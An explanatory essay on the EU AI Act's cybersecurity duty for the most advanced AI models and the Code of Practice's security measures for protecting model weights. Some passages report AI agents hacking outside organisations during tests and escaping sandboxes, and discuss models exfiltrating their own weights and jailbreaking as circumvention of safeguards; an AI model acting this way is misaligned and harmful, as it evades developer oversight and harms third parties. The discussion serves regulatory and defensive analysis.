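# The EU AI Act's Cybersecurity Duty for the Most Advanced AI Models, and Who Checks Compliance

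## What is the cybersecurity duty, and whom does it bind?

Most of the rules in the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, concern particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. One chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. Developers of the most capable of these models have an extra duty under Article 55(1)(d) to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", though the Act does not define "adequate". The duty covers both the model and its physical infrastructure, roughly the machines and buildings that hold it.

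### Why a stolen model matters

The main thing to protect is the model's weights, also called its parameters. In a large AI model, these are billions of numbers stored in files. Training adjusts them, often over months and on thousands of chips, until the model answers well. Running the finished model takes far less hardware than training it, so a thief who copies the files gets the result of the training and pays only for the machines to run the model.

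The thief also gets a less restrained model than the public does. Many of the safeguards that stop a commercial model from helping a would-be poisoner are not in the weights. The developer filters questions and answers, watches for abuse and closes accounts, and the thief avoids all of this. The model is also trained to refuse some requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove those refusals with a little more training.

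The developer also cannot undo a theft. At a press briefing in September 2026, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models, according to Patrick Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) on the German site KIberblick. A recall binds the company that sells the model, so it would not affect a stolen copy on someone else's server.

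The European Commission describes the aim of the duty in its *General FAQ* on the rules as preventing "theft, misuse or widespread consequences of malfunction". This aim covers more than theft. An attacker who secretly altered the weights without stealing them could do harm through every product built on the model.

### Which models fall in the strictest tier

The Act has two tiers of general-purpose model, divided in practice by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold for the lower tier at about 10^23 floating-point operations, for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the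 training data, so a model with one billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens uses about 10^23 operations. Providers in this tier must produce technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but they have no duty under Article 55.

That article applies only to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, that comes with the most advanced capabilities. A model meets the legal test if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Capability is hard to measure, so Article 51 presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By the same rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would reach that threshold.

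The Commission learns about most such models from their providers. A provider should estimate its compute before the main training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. The compute total includes fine-tuning and generating non-public synthetic training data, even data the developer later discards. It excludes failed experiments and the training of the "parent" model in distillation, the technique of teaching a smaller model from a larger one's outputs. A distilled model could therefore be well worth stealing and still fall below the 10^25 threshold. The duty might apply to it anyway, because the Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model, but the guidelines don't make clear whether this includes distilled versions.

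A provider whose model is over the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission does not accept the argument that a model poses no systemic risk because the provider has already put protections in place, including security measures.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as having systemic risk. It may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and compute. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

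### Which companies that covers

It is hard to identify the models in this tier. The official text, online as the European Commission's *Article 52*, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets. Officials have said little publicly, however. According to Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed in September 2026 that it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI, but would not discuss which versions of their models are available in the EU. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral, but grouped makers of systemic-risk models with makers of "foundation models", so it is unclear which companies belong in which category. The flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are almost certainly over the 10^25 threshold. For smaller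 developers, outsiders have to rely on estimates.

A company that offers its model in the EU is a provider wherever it is based. If it is based outside the EU, in San Francisco or Hangzhou for example, it must appoint a representative in the Union. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider, but the European Commission sets a high threshold, requiring that the modification use more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

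The duty also applies to providers that haven't signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook from July 2025 that is one way to demonstrate compliance. Meta declined to sign it, PPC Land reported that month, but Article 55 still applies to any Meta model in the strictest tier.

The duty still applies if a developer publishes the model's weights. The Act exempts some open-source developers from part of the paperwork, but not if their model carries systemic risk. This is slightly odd, since weights that anyone can download don't need protection from theft. Presumably the duty matters mainly before release, when the developer may still find a reason not to publish.

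A more serious uncertainty is whether the duty covers models that are never released to the public. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the protection "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle", which the Commission counts from the start of the large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training. A developer therefore has to guard the weights from then on. But the Act binds those who place a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap by treating a model as on the market once a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that a company keeps purely for its own research still appears to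 fall outside the duty, although it could be worth more to a thief than the released one. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

### The three duties beside it

Cybersecurity is point (d) of the four duties in Article 55(1), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out in full. Under the other three, providers must (a) evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, where testers try to make a model misbehave; (b) assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level; and (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

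The other three duties depend on the cybersecurity duty. Suppose an evaluation finds that a model, with its filters switched on, gives no useful help with making a weapon. That finding no longer holds if the weights are stolen, because the thief will run the model without the filters. Incident reporting is linked even more directly, because the European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents and expressly includes the exfiltration (unauthorized copying) of model parameters. The authorities should therefore hear of a theft if the developer notices it. The public may not, since Article 55(3) makes the information that providers hand over confidential.

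People often confuse the duty with the separate concern that someone will use a model to carry out cyberattacks, which falls under evaluation and risk mitigation. The two are especially easy to confuse now because the first big test of the new rules involves hacking. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was in question whether the Act covers models that escape their testing environment. Because those cases concern what the models did to others, resolving them would not establish how well either company guards its weights.

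The two concerns overlap in one case, "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights to somewhere outside the developer's control. The Commission's reference to exfiltration includes this case. Points (b) and (d) would both apply, because the model would be carrying out the theft as well as being stolen.

The Act also has a separate cybersecurity rule, Article 15, for high-risk AI systems, which include tools for sorting CVs or scoring credit. The Act distinguishes systems from models. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system. Article 15 covers whether a high-risk system can withstand manipulation, such as inputs designed to fool a credit-scoring tool. Article 55(1)(d) covers the security of the underlying model and of the place where its developer keeps it. If a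 bank's credit-scoring tool runs on one of the most advanced models, both rules are relevant, but they may well bind different companies. The two rules also have different start dates, with the high-risk rules applying only from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### When the duty applies

Providers have had the cybersecurity duty since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches for the first year. During that year, its AI Office received information and held "technical compliance dialogues". Most of the relevant providers signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines.

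A provider that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring it into compliance. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a version released in 2026 could arguably still count as an old one if the first release from that run came before August 2025. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models benefit from the transition and to document their reasons. The extra time may make little practical difference to security, because a developer that keeps old and new weights on the same infrastructure has to protect that infrastructure for the new ones anyway.

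The EU amended the Act in 2026, through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the enforcement powers did. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which is why Article 15 now lags so far behind. It left the position of the most advanced models almost untouched:

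- The 10^25 presumption stands. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which flags amendments from the Omnibus, has none in that article, and Article 52 on notification and designation has none either.
- The chapter on general-purpose models still applies from 2 August 2025, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows from the amended text.
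- The 2027 deadline for older models is the same as before. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* prints old and new wording together, and the paragraph on these models has not changed.
- Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 as planned, and Wilson Sonsini lists cybersecurity protection among the duties that providers should now review.

CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) describes the most closely related change, a new exclusive role for the AI Office in overseeing AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a company's chatbot built on its own model. This widens what the office supervises but does not add to what a developer must do to protect its model's weights.

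### The public bodies involved

Only the European Commission can enforce the duty, and its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, supports EU institutions and member states with technical expertise and coordination. National cybersecurity authorities, such as Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI, specialise in defending networks and responding to attacks. Article 55 mentions neither ENISA nor the national cybersecurity authorities. Besides the Commission and its AI Office, it mentions only the "national competent authorities" that may receive incident reports. Each member state chooses these authorities to apply the AI Act, and they need not have any experience of defending a data centre.

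## What does "an adequate level" of protection mean in law?

Article 55(1)(d) provides very little to check a developer's security against. It doesn't list controls, specify an attacker to defend against or set a test. Lawyers must infer its meaning from the rest of the Act and its recitals, and they don't all agree. The Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law, the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's general-purpose AI provisions, appeared in April 2026. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

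### "Ensure" and "adequate"

On the ordinary meaning of "ensure", a provider that tried hard but fell short of the adequate level has not complied. That level is still some way below perfect security, so a successful theft would not by itself prove non-compliance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) argues that Article 15, the separate rule for high-risk systems, can't require complete resistance to attack, because nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to defences. The same reasoning should apply to Article 55.

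Article 15, however, requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, while Article 55 requires an "adequate" one. Nolte and colleagues ask whether the difference matters. In everyday English, "adequate" means good enough, while "appropriate" means right for the situation. On that basis, Article 55 might set only a minimum and Article 15 a stricter standard. They suggest that lawmakers may have settled for a minimum because a general-purpose model has so many uses that its provider will struggle to identify the specific risks.

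They also give two arguments for treating the words as synonyms. Recital 115, which explains the duty, uses both in one sentence. And many language versions of the Act use one word for both, including the French (*approprié*), Spanish (*adecuado*), German (*angemessen*) and Italian (*adeguato*).

The argument that the terms are synonyms looks stronger. All language versions of an EU law have equal force, so a distinction missing from many of them is weak support for a lower standard. The suggested reason for a lower standard is also odd. The strictest tier exists because these models could cause large-scale harm, so it would be strange if the law let a company guard them less carefully than a tool for sorting CVs. Nolte and colleagues leave the question open and want it settled through technical standards.

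If the words do mean the same thing, the required level of protection depends on the risk. A provider's security measures could then be adequate for last year's model but inadequate, unchanged, for a more capable one.

An "adequate level" is hard to turn into a test because the risk is "systemic risk". *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act makes this a flexible but uncertain legal category. The Act gives providers of high-risk systems more guidance. Article 8 requires them to take account of the state of the art, and Article 9 requires a risk-management process that brings the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. Point (d) has no equivalent of either requirement.

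The nearest substitute is point (b) of the same article, which requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It seems natural to read this together with the cybersecurity duty, so that the risk assessment determines how much security the model needs. But the provider writes that assessment, so if it underestimates what malicious actors could do with its model, it will also underestimate the protection required. The AI Office would then have to challenge the risk assessment before it could challenge the level of security.

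### What recital 115 adds

Recital 115 is the closest the Act comes to a definition. Recitals are not strictly binding, but the EU's Court of Justice has given them great weight, as Nolte and colleagues point out. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115*, lists the threats that a provider should consider:

- accidental leakage of the model, for instance if an engineer copies the weights to a public folder by mistake
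- unauthorised release, for instance by an employee who publishes the weights on purpose
- circumvention of safety measures
- cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft of the model.

The recital's mention of accidental leakage is important because the Act elsewhere separates accidents from attacks. In Article 15, "cybersecurity" concerns deliberate attacks and "robustness" concerns errors and faults. Nolte and colleagues criticise this split because the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 already defined cybersecurity to cover both. They also found that the most advanced models have no robustness duty. Article 55 does not require them to keep working well on noisy data or on data unlike their training data. They suspect that this is a side effect of the negotiations, because the first draft of the Act did not deal with general-purpose models. The omission matters for reliability but hardly for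 theft. Because the recital mentions leakage, carelessness with the weights should still count as a security failure.

Circumvention of safety measures fits less easily under cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues take it to mean jailbreaking, the use of crafted prompts to get round a model's refusals. On that reading, a developer whose public chatbot is easy to jailbreak has a cybersecurity problem in law, however secure its data centre is. The *Code of Practice* (2025) instead limits its security commitment to unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft, and covers safety mitigations in a separate commitment. This division is sensible, since preventing theft and preventing jailbreaks take different skills, but it does not bind a court.

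Besides the weights, the recital lists algorithms, servers and data sets as things to secure. An attacker who tampers with training data can plant unwanted behaviour in the finished model without touching the weights. Stealing the training methods gives a thief much of the research needed to build a model, though not the model itself. Servers are the obvious part of a model's "physical infrastructure". Neither the article nor the recital exempts rented servers, so a developer that trains in another company's data centre presumably has to secure them through its contract with that company.

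The recital mentions protecting these assets through operational security, cybersecurity policies, technical solutions, and digital and physical access controls. This list is broader than Article 15's cybersecurity paragraph, which covers only technical solutions, a limitation that Nolte and colleagues discuss. For a frontier developer, the rules on who may enter a server room or copy a file are likely to matter as much as any software.

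However, the recital's wording is weak. Providers "should duly consider" the threats, and securing the assets "could" help. A provider that left out one of the listed measures would not automatically be in breach, but one that had never considered insider theft would find its position hard to defend.

Article 55 also leaves a gap in testing. It requires providers to test their models adversarially, but Nolte and colleagues distinguish two activities called red teaming. One is attacking a model with crafted inputs, and the other, which is older, is attacking an organisation's whole systems or networks. The testing duty in Article 55 concerns the model, so a provider could comply with it in full without anyone having tried to break into the network that holds the weights. Nothing in point (d) expressly requires such an attempt.

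### Does the duty start before release?

The Act does not define the "entire model lifecycle" over which recital 115 extends the protection "if appropriate". Several provisions suggest that the duty begins only when the provider places the model on the EU market. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models". Article 3(63) excludes pre-release research models, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before release. Recital 97 states that the obligations should apply once the models are on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy specialists, also treats the Act as regulating only models on the EU market.

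Despite the amount of text supporting it, the view that every obligation begins at release is hard to reconcile with Article 55 itself. Point (b) covers risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, and it is hard to see why it would mention development if every obligation began at release. The notification rule also suggests that obligations can begin earlier, because its two-week deadline can fall well before training ends. A strict reader could reply that the drafters mentioned development in point (b) but not in point (d). The recital partly answers this objection, as do the Commission's guidelines, which start the lifecycle at the large pre-training run. The *Code of Practice* omits the words "if appropriate", so signatories commit to protecting the model throughout its lifecycle.

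Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a paper written for the Cambridge Commentary, makes a useful distinction here. What a provider owes before release, for a model that the Act covers, is a separate question from whether the Act covers a model that the public never gets. (Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.)

**A model still in training.** The provisions can be reconciled if the developer goes on to release the model. Release brings the model under the Act, and the provider must then have protected it since pre-training began. But this makes the duty depend on a later decision. If thieves copy the weights halfway through training and the developer then cancels the release, it may never have owed the duty at all, so developers could escape the duty by cancelling. A developer that does plan to release needs to protect the model from the start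 of pre-training, because it can't secure a training run retroactively.

After the 2026 hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, people disagreed about whether the Act applies to a model still in testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays two views given to Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official said that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by December, people familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption.

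The official's test could also apply to stolen weights. If someone copied a model from a test cluster in California and used it against people in the EU, the effect on the EU market would be much the same as if the model had escaped. The Commission could then act, but too late to help. The official's position is also in tension with the Commission's own guidelines on the lifecycle. Perhaps the best way to reconcile them is that the provider owes the duty from the start, but the Commission chooses not to enforce it until the model escapes or is stolen. Even so, the Commission is already asking about the period before then. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office's first requests for information cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

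Pistillo argues that the Act probably also covers many models used only inside the company that developed them. Companies usually build a model into a system, such as a coding agent with access to files and tools. The Act covers systems that a provider puts into service, which includes supplying them "for own use in the Union". Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. An in-house coding agent would therefore bring the underlying model under the Act.

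He also argues that if the Act left these models out, it would apply to simpler AI systems that a company uses internally but not to the most capable ones. A model can be available internally long before its public release. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before the public did.

The weak point in the coding-agent argument is recital 97 itself, which seems to counter it directly. The recital goes on to state that the obligations for models should "in any case not apply" where a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Geography is another problem, since an agent that only staff in San Francisco use is not obviously in use "in the Union". Pistillo points to Article 2(1)(c), which covers systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it, but the cybersecurity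 duty applies to models, not systems.

Pistillo is more persuasive on the research exemption, which is narrower than people tend to assume. He reads Article 2(6) as exempting a model only if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which the company built it and uses it. On that reading, a general-purpose model that the company also uses to draft contracts would not be exempt.

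The gap is probably smaller than the strict reading suggests. The Commission counts models by pre-training run, so the duty should already cover an unreleased version of a released model. It may also cover an internal model that screens a public chatbot's conversations for abuse, since that model is arguably essential to the service. The remaining gap is models used only for research that come from a separate pre-training run. There may be few of these, but they could include a company's most capable model.

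### How a provider can demonstrate compliance

Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to show that they comply. They can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published, and after that they can follow the standard. A provider that does neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the Commission then accepts. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities have to assume that the provider complies with an obligation, as far as the standard covers it, unless they can show otherwise.

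Signing the Code does not bring the same presumption, though people often claim it does. Article 55(2) attaches the presumption only to harmonised standards, as does Article 53(4), the matching provision for all general-purpose models, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The *Code of Practice* includes the caveat in its stated objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

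Suppose a signatory carries out every security measure in the Code but still loses its model weights through a weakness the Code does not address. It can offer its adherence as evidence, probably good evidence, that its protection was adequate, but the Commission could still find that it was not. If the company had followed a harmonised standard that covered the duty, the Commission would first have had to overcome the presumption that the company complied. A company may also refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, but it must then make its own case that its security is adequate.

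The Code is also likely to influence how officials judge the security of non-signatories, because there is little else to compare them with. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse of AI agents, while the Code requires extensive measures on misuse and cybersecurity.

A certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act can also establish that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Article 55, which applies to the most advanced models, has no such provision, so no certificate automatically establishes that a developer's data centre is secure enough.

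As of early December 2026, there appears to be no harmonised standard for Article 55, so providers cannot yet rely on the presumption of conformity. The Commission asked the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act by 30 April 2025. According to Nolte and colleagues, that request covers cybersecurity, but for AI systems rather than models. A standard on protecting a credit-scoring tool from manipulated inputs would be of little use in deciding how to guard model weights.

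A future standard might not be stricter than the Code. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's involvement in writing standards could dilute the constraints on AI agents, and the same could happen to security requirements. Because Article 55(2) lets providers rely on codes only until a standard is published, a weaker standard could replace the Code and still give providers greater legal protection.

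## What does the Code of Practice ask developers to do?

Article 55 describes the required level of cybersecurity only as "adequate", while the Code lists 25 security measures. The list is in an appendix to the Safety and Security chapter, which independent experts wrote over nine months at the Commission's request. Their final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains ten commitments. Commitment 6 covers security, and Commitment 7 covers what a signatory must report to the AI Office.

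### What Commitment 6 covers, and for how long

Signatories commit to the Act's "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Commitment 6 adds to the Act by saying that this protection must be good enough to make the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft "acceptable". The Code doesn't define "acceptable", just as the Act doesn't define "adequate", but Commitment 4 requires each signatory to write and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. Each signatory must also add a safety margin, partly to allow for attackers who get round its protections.

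A signatory may keep developing, selling or using a model only while it judges the risks acceptable. In principle, weak security could therefore stop a training run as well as a release.

The commitment lasts for the model's whole lifecycle and ends only when the weights become publicly available for download or the company securely deletes them. A developer that withdraws a model from sale but keeps a copy for research must therefore keep protecting that copy. The text doesn't specify who must have made the weights public, so on a literal reading the commitment would also end if thieves posted them online. That makes some sense, because protecting the developer's copy would no longer keep the weights secret.

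### Naming the attackers

Measure 6.1 requires a signatory to set a Security Goal that states which attackers its protections are meant to stop. The goal must cover at least insiders, outside attackers without state backing (whom the glossary defines by team size and budget), and "other expected threat actors". The signatory makes the initial judgment about whether a foreign intelligence service is "expected". In setting the goal, the signatory must consider the expected capabilities of its models as well as their current ones.

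Anthropic had something like a Security Goal before the Code was final. Its safety policy defined a security standard called ASL-3, and a May 2025 Anthropic report described measures meant to protect model weights from non-state attackers, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems and a rule requiring two people to authorise certain actions. When announcing that it would sign the Code, Anthropic noted that it had recently clarified which attackers the standard covered. Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compared companies' safety frameworks with the Code, found that Anthropic's framework clearly defined which attackers were in and out of scope. Anthropic's models have become far more capable since then, so the 2025 goal is a better guide to the format of a Security Goal than to the company's present defences.

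AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents the Security Goal as helpful for assessing whether a company's security is adequate. It does help, because the goal names an attacker that a tester can imitate, which is more specific than a standard of "adequate" security. But the company chooses the attacker, so it can set a modest goal that is easy to meet. If the AI Office objects, it will have to dispute risk criteria that the company also wrote. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) argues more broadly that providers' own criteria still partly define compliance, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make their choices visible.

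### Meeting the goal in stages

Measure 6.2 requires signatories to put in place appropriate measures to meet the goal, "including" those in Appendix 4. Under the glossary's definition of "including", the appendix's 25 measures are a minimum that can be added to. A company that names a stronger attacker may need much more.

The company may introduce the measures in stages as the model becomes more capable. This is reasonable because the weights are little more than random numbers at the start of training, so they are not worth stealing. The company's Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages risk across its models, must outline the security measures that each level of risk would require. The company must also estimate when it will reach the next level.

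Staged protections can come too late. A developer may learn from testing that its model has had a dangerous capability for weeks. If the developer strengthens security only after the test, a thief may already have copied the weights. The requirement to consider expected capabilities should push companies to upgrade early, but how well this works depends on how accurate their forecasts are.

### General network security

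Each entry in Appendix 4 pairs an objective with a method for achieving it. The four entries in Appendix 4.1 are ordinary good practice for any large company.

Signatories must manage identities and access strictly to keep outsiders off the network. They must require strong passwords, as well as multi-factor authentication so that a stolen password is not enough to log in. They must also limit the sharing of accounts and devices so that investigators can see who did what. Under the 802.1X standard, a device has to identify itself before it can join the network. In a "zero trust" design, being on the office network does not give a person or program access to anything, so an intruder who takes over one laptop can't automatically reach other systems. Wireless networks need the same protection as wired ones, and guests need a separate network.

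The next objective is to reduce the risk of social engineering, which means tricking staff into letting an attacker in. The listed method is filtering emails for suspicious attachments and links, which does not protect against a phone call from someone pretending to work in the IT department.

Policies on removable media, such as USB sticks, reduce the risk that staff bring in malicious software. Regular updates fix software flaws before attackers can use them.

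### Stored and moving weights

Appendix 4.2 protects "unreleased model parameters". This presumably means weights that the developer has not published, including those of a model that customers can already use through a website. Ending the protection when the product launches would conflict with Commitment 6, which continues until the weights are downloadable or deleted.

There are six measures:

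- **A register of copies.** The company records every device and location where it stores weights. Without one, it could overlook a forgotten copy on an old test server.
- **Control over copying.** Access controls apply to every device that stores weights, and an alert goes off if someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage, such as a personal laptop.
- **Encryption in storage and in transit.** A thief who takes a disk or taps a cable gets only scrambled data. The encryption must have at least 256-bit security, which puts guessing the key out of reach. The keys belong on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to keep them away from ordinary software.
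- **Decryption only into temporary memory.** The company may decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. This avoids leaving a readable copy on a disk.
- **Confidential computing.** The processor runs the model in a sealed area that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read, and supplies cryptographic proof of what is running there. This protects weights while they are in use, when ordinary encryption does not.
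- **Physical security.** Only staff who need to be there may enter data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and the company regularly inspects them for unauthorised people or devices.

Confidential computing matters most for a developer that rents its machines, because it reduces the developer's need to trust the data centre's staff. It is one of the measures the Code requires only "as appropriate", so a company could decide that it is not appropriate yet, perhaps because it slows the model down or the hardware isn't ready, and still claim to follow the list.

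### Interfaces to the weights

Appendix 4.3 covers the interfaces through which programs and people reach a running model, from the software that answers customers' questions to the tools researchers use for experiments.

The company must explicitly authorise each person and program that needs access to the weights, enforce this with multi-factor authentication and check the permissions at least every six months. The check can find, for example, an engineer who moved to another team and kept the old access. The company must also have a security team review the interface software for flaws and leaks, or use automated reviews as strict as those for its other sensitive code. It must limit how many people can reach the weights through an interface without such protections, since an attacker could take over any of their accounts or bribe someone to use one.

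The remaining measure is to harden the interfaces against theft, for example by capping their output so that copying a model takes longer. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it through an interface limited to one megabyte per second would take about 23 days. Ordinary users would hardly notice the cap, because a written answer is only a few kilobytes. A thief could shorten the time by compressing the weights or using several interfaces at once, but the security team would still have a fair chance of noticing.

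### Insiders, including the model itself

The Code defines insider threats broadly. They include disgruntled employees, spies who get themselves hired, senior managers and accidental leaks. They also include AI models, so developers must defend against their own products.

Appendix 4.4 has four measures, including background checks and staff training. The checks cover employees and contractors who could gain access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control such access. They can expose a false identity or a criminal record, but not someone whom a foreign intelligence service recruits a year later. The training covers how to recognise and report insider threats.

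The Code lists sandboxing as the measure against a model that tries to copy itself out. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the model can run code without reaching the rest of the network. It works only if the developer configures it correctly and the model can't find a flaw in it. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked outside organisations in 2026 did so during tests, so developers can't assume that isolation will hold. An output cap also slows down a model, as it does a human thief, and encryption would leave the model with a useless file if it couldn't reach the keys.

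The fourth measure is to check training data for signs of tampering, to reduce the risk of sabotage. An insider could also sabotage a model by altering the training code or editing the weights directly. The objective covers these attacks, since it refers to sabotage of "training and use", but checking the training data would not detect them.

### Checking that the protections work

Appendix 4.5 matters most for checking whether the other measures are in place and working. It requires Signatories to obtain assurance, in seven ways, that their protections meet the Security Goal.

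The first is a regular security review by independent outsiders, which the Code requires only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A company that rates its own security team highly can therefore skip the review, though it is poorly placed to judge whether its own experts are good enough. The Code is stricter about testing models for dangerous capabilities. Signatories must use qualified outside testers as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one with acceptable risks or they searched properly and failed to appoint anyone. One argument for the difference is that an outside reviewer who learns exactly how a company protects its model weights becomes a security risk too, but banks and defence contractors accept that risk.

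The second is frequent red-teaming of the company's controls on network and physical access, which partly fills the gap in Article 55's testing duty. The red team can consist of the company's own employees, and the Code does not specify how often "frequent" is.

Bug bounties reward outsiders who find and report flaws in a company's public-facing systems. They bring in many more testers than the company could hire, but these testers don't have access to the internal network where the weights are. The Code requires outside reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks".

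The other four measures have no such qualifier:

- periodic integrity tests of staff, which check whether the defences against insiders work
- secure channels through which outsiders can report security problems
- software on all networks and devices that detects suspicious activity
- a security team that watches for alerts, responds to breaches and restores systems afterwards.

If that team finds that someone, or the model itself, has taken the weights out of secure storage, Commitment 9 normally requires the company to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of becoming aware of the incident. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

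### Replacing a listed measure

A signatory may replace any of the listed methods with an alternative that achieves the same objective, for instance because its computer systems work differently. If a company's staff log in with physical security keys instead of passwords, it doesn't meet Appendix 4.1's requirement to enforce strong passwords, but it still keeps intruders out, probably more effectively. A fixed list would penalise that company and would also become outdated.

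The rule gives developers more or less freedom depending on how the Code words each objective. Most objectives for stored weights begin with "prevention", so a replacement must prevent unauthorised copying, not just make it less likely. Many of the others call only for a "reduction of the risk", which almost any sensible step would achieve at least a little.

The wording of the objectives affects which assurance measures a company can replace. The objective of outside reviews is "independent external validation", so a company that needs one can't substitute an internal audit. The objective of red-teaming is to validate access controls and find gaps in security. A company could argue that automated scanning achieves this, although scanning doesn't test whether an intruder could talk their way past a receptionist.

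### What the Model Report must contain

A signatory has to explain its security to the AI Office in its Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires a description of:

- the Security Goal
- all the security measures in place
- how the measures meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or other relevant guidance
- why any replacement for a listed measure achieves the same objective.

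The Code gives *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example of guidance. This report from the US research organisation RAND sets out security levels for defending against increasingly capable attackers. Signatories don't have to reach any of these levels. They only have to describe how closely they align with such guidance, so a company that truthfully reported little alignment would still satisfy the reporting rule. But RAND's levels would let the AI Office compare companies that describe their security in different terms.

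The company must also attach any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. A company that had no such review does not have to justify this in the report, although it must justify using no outside evaluators for its model tests.

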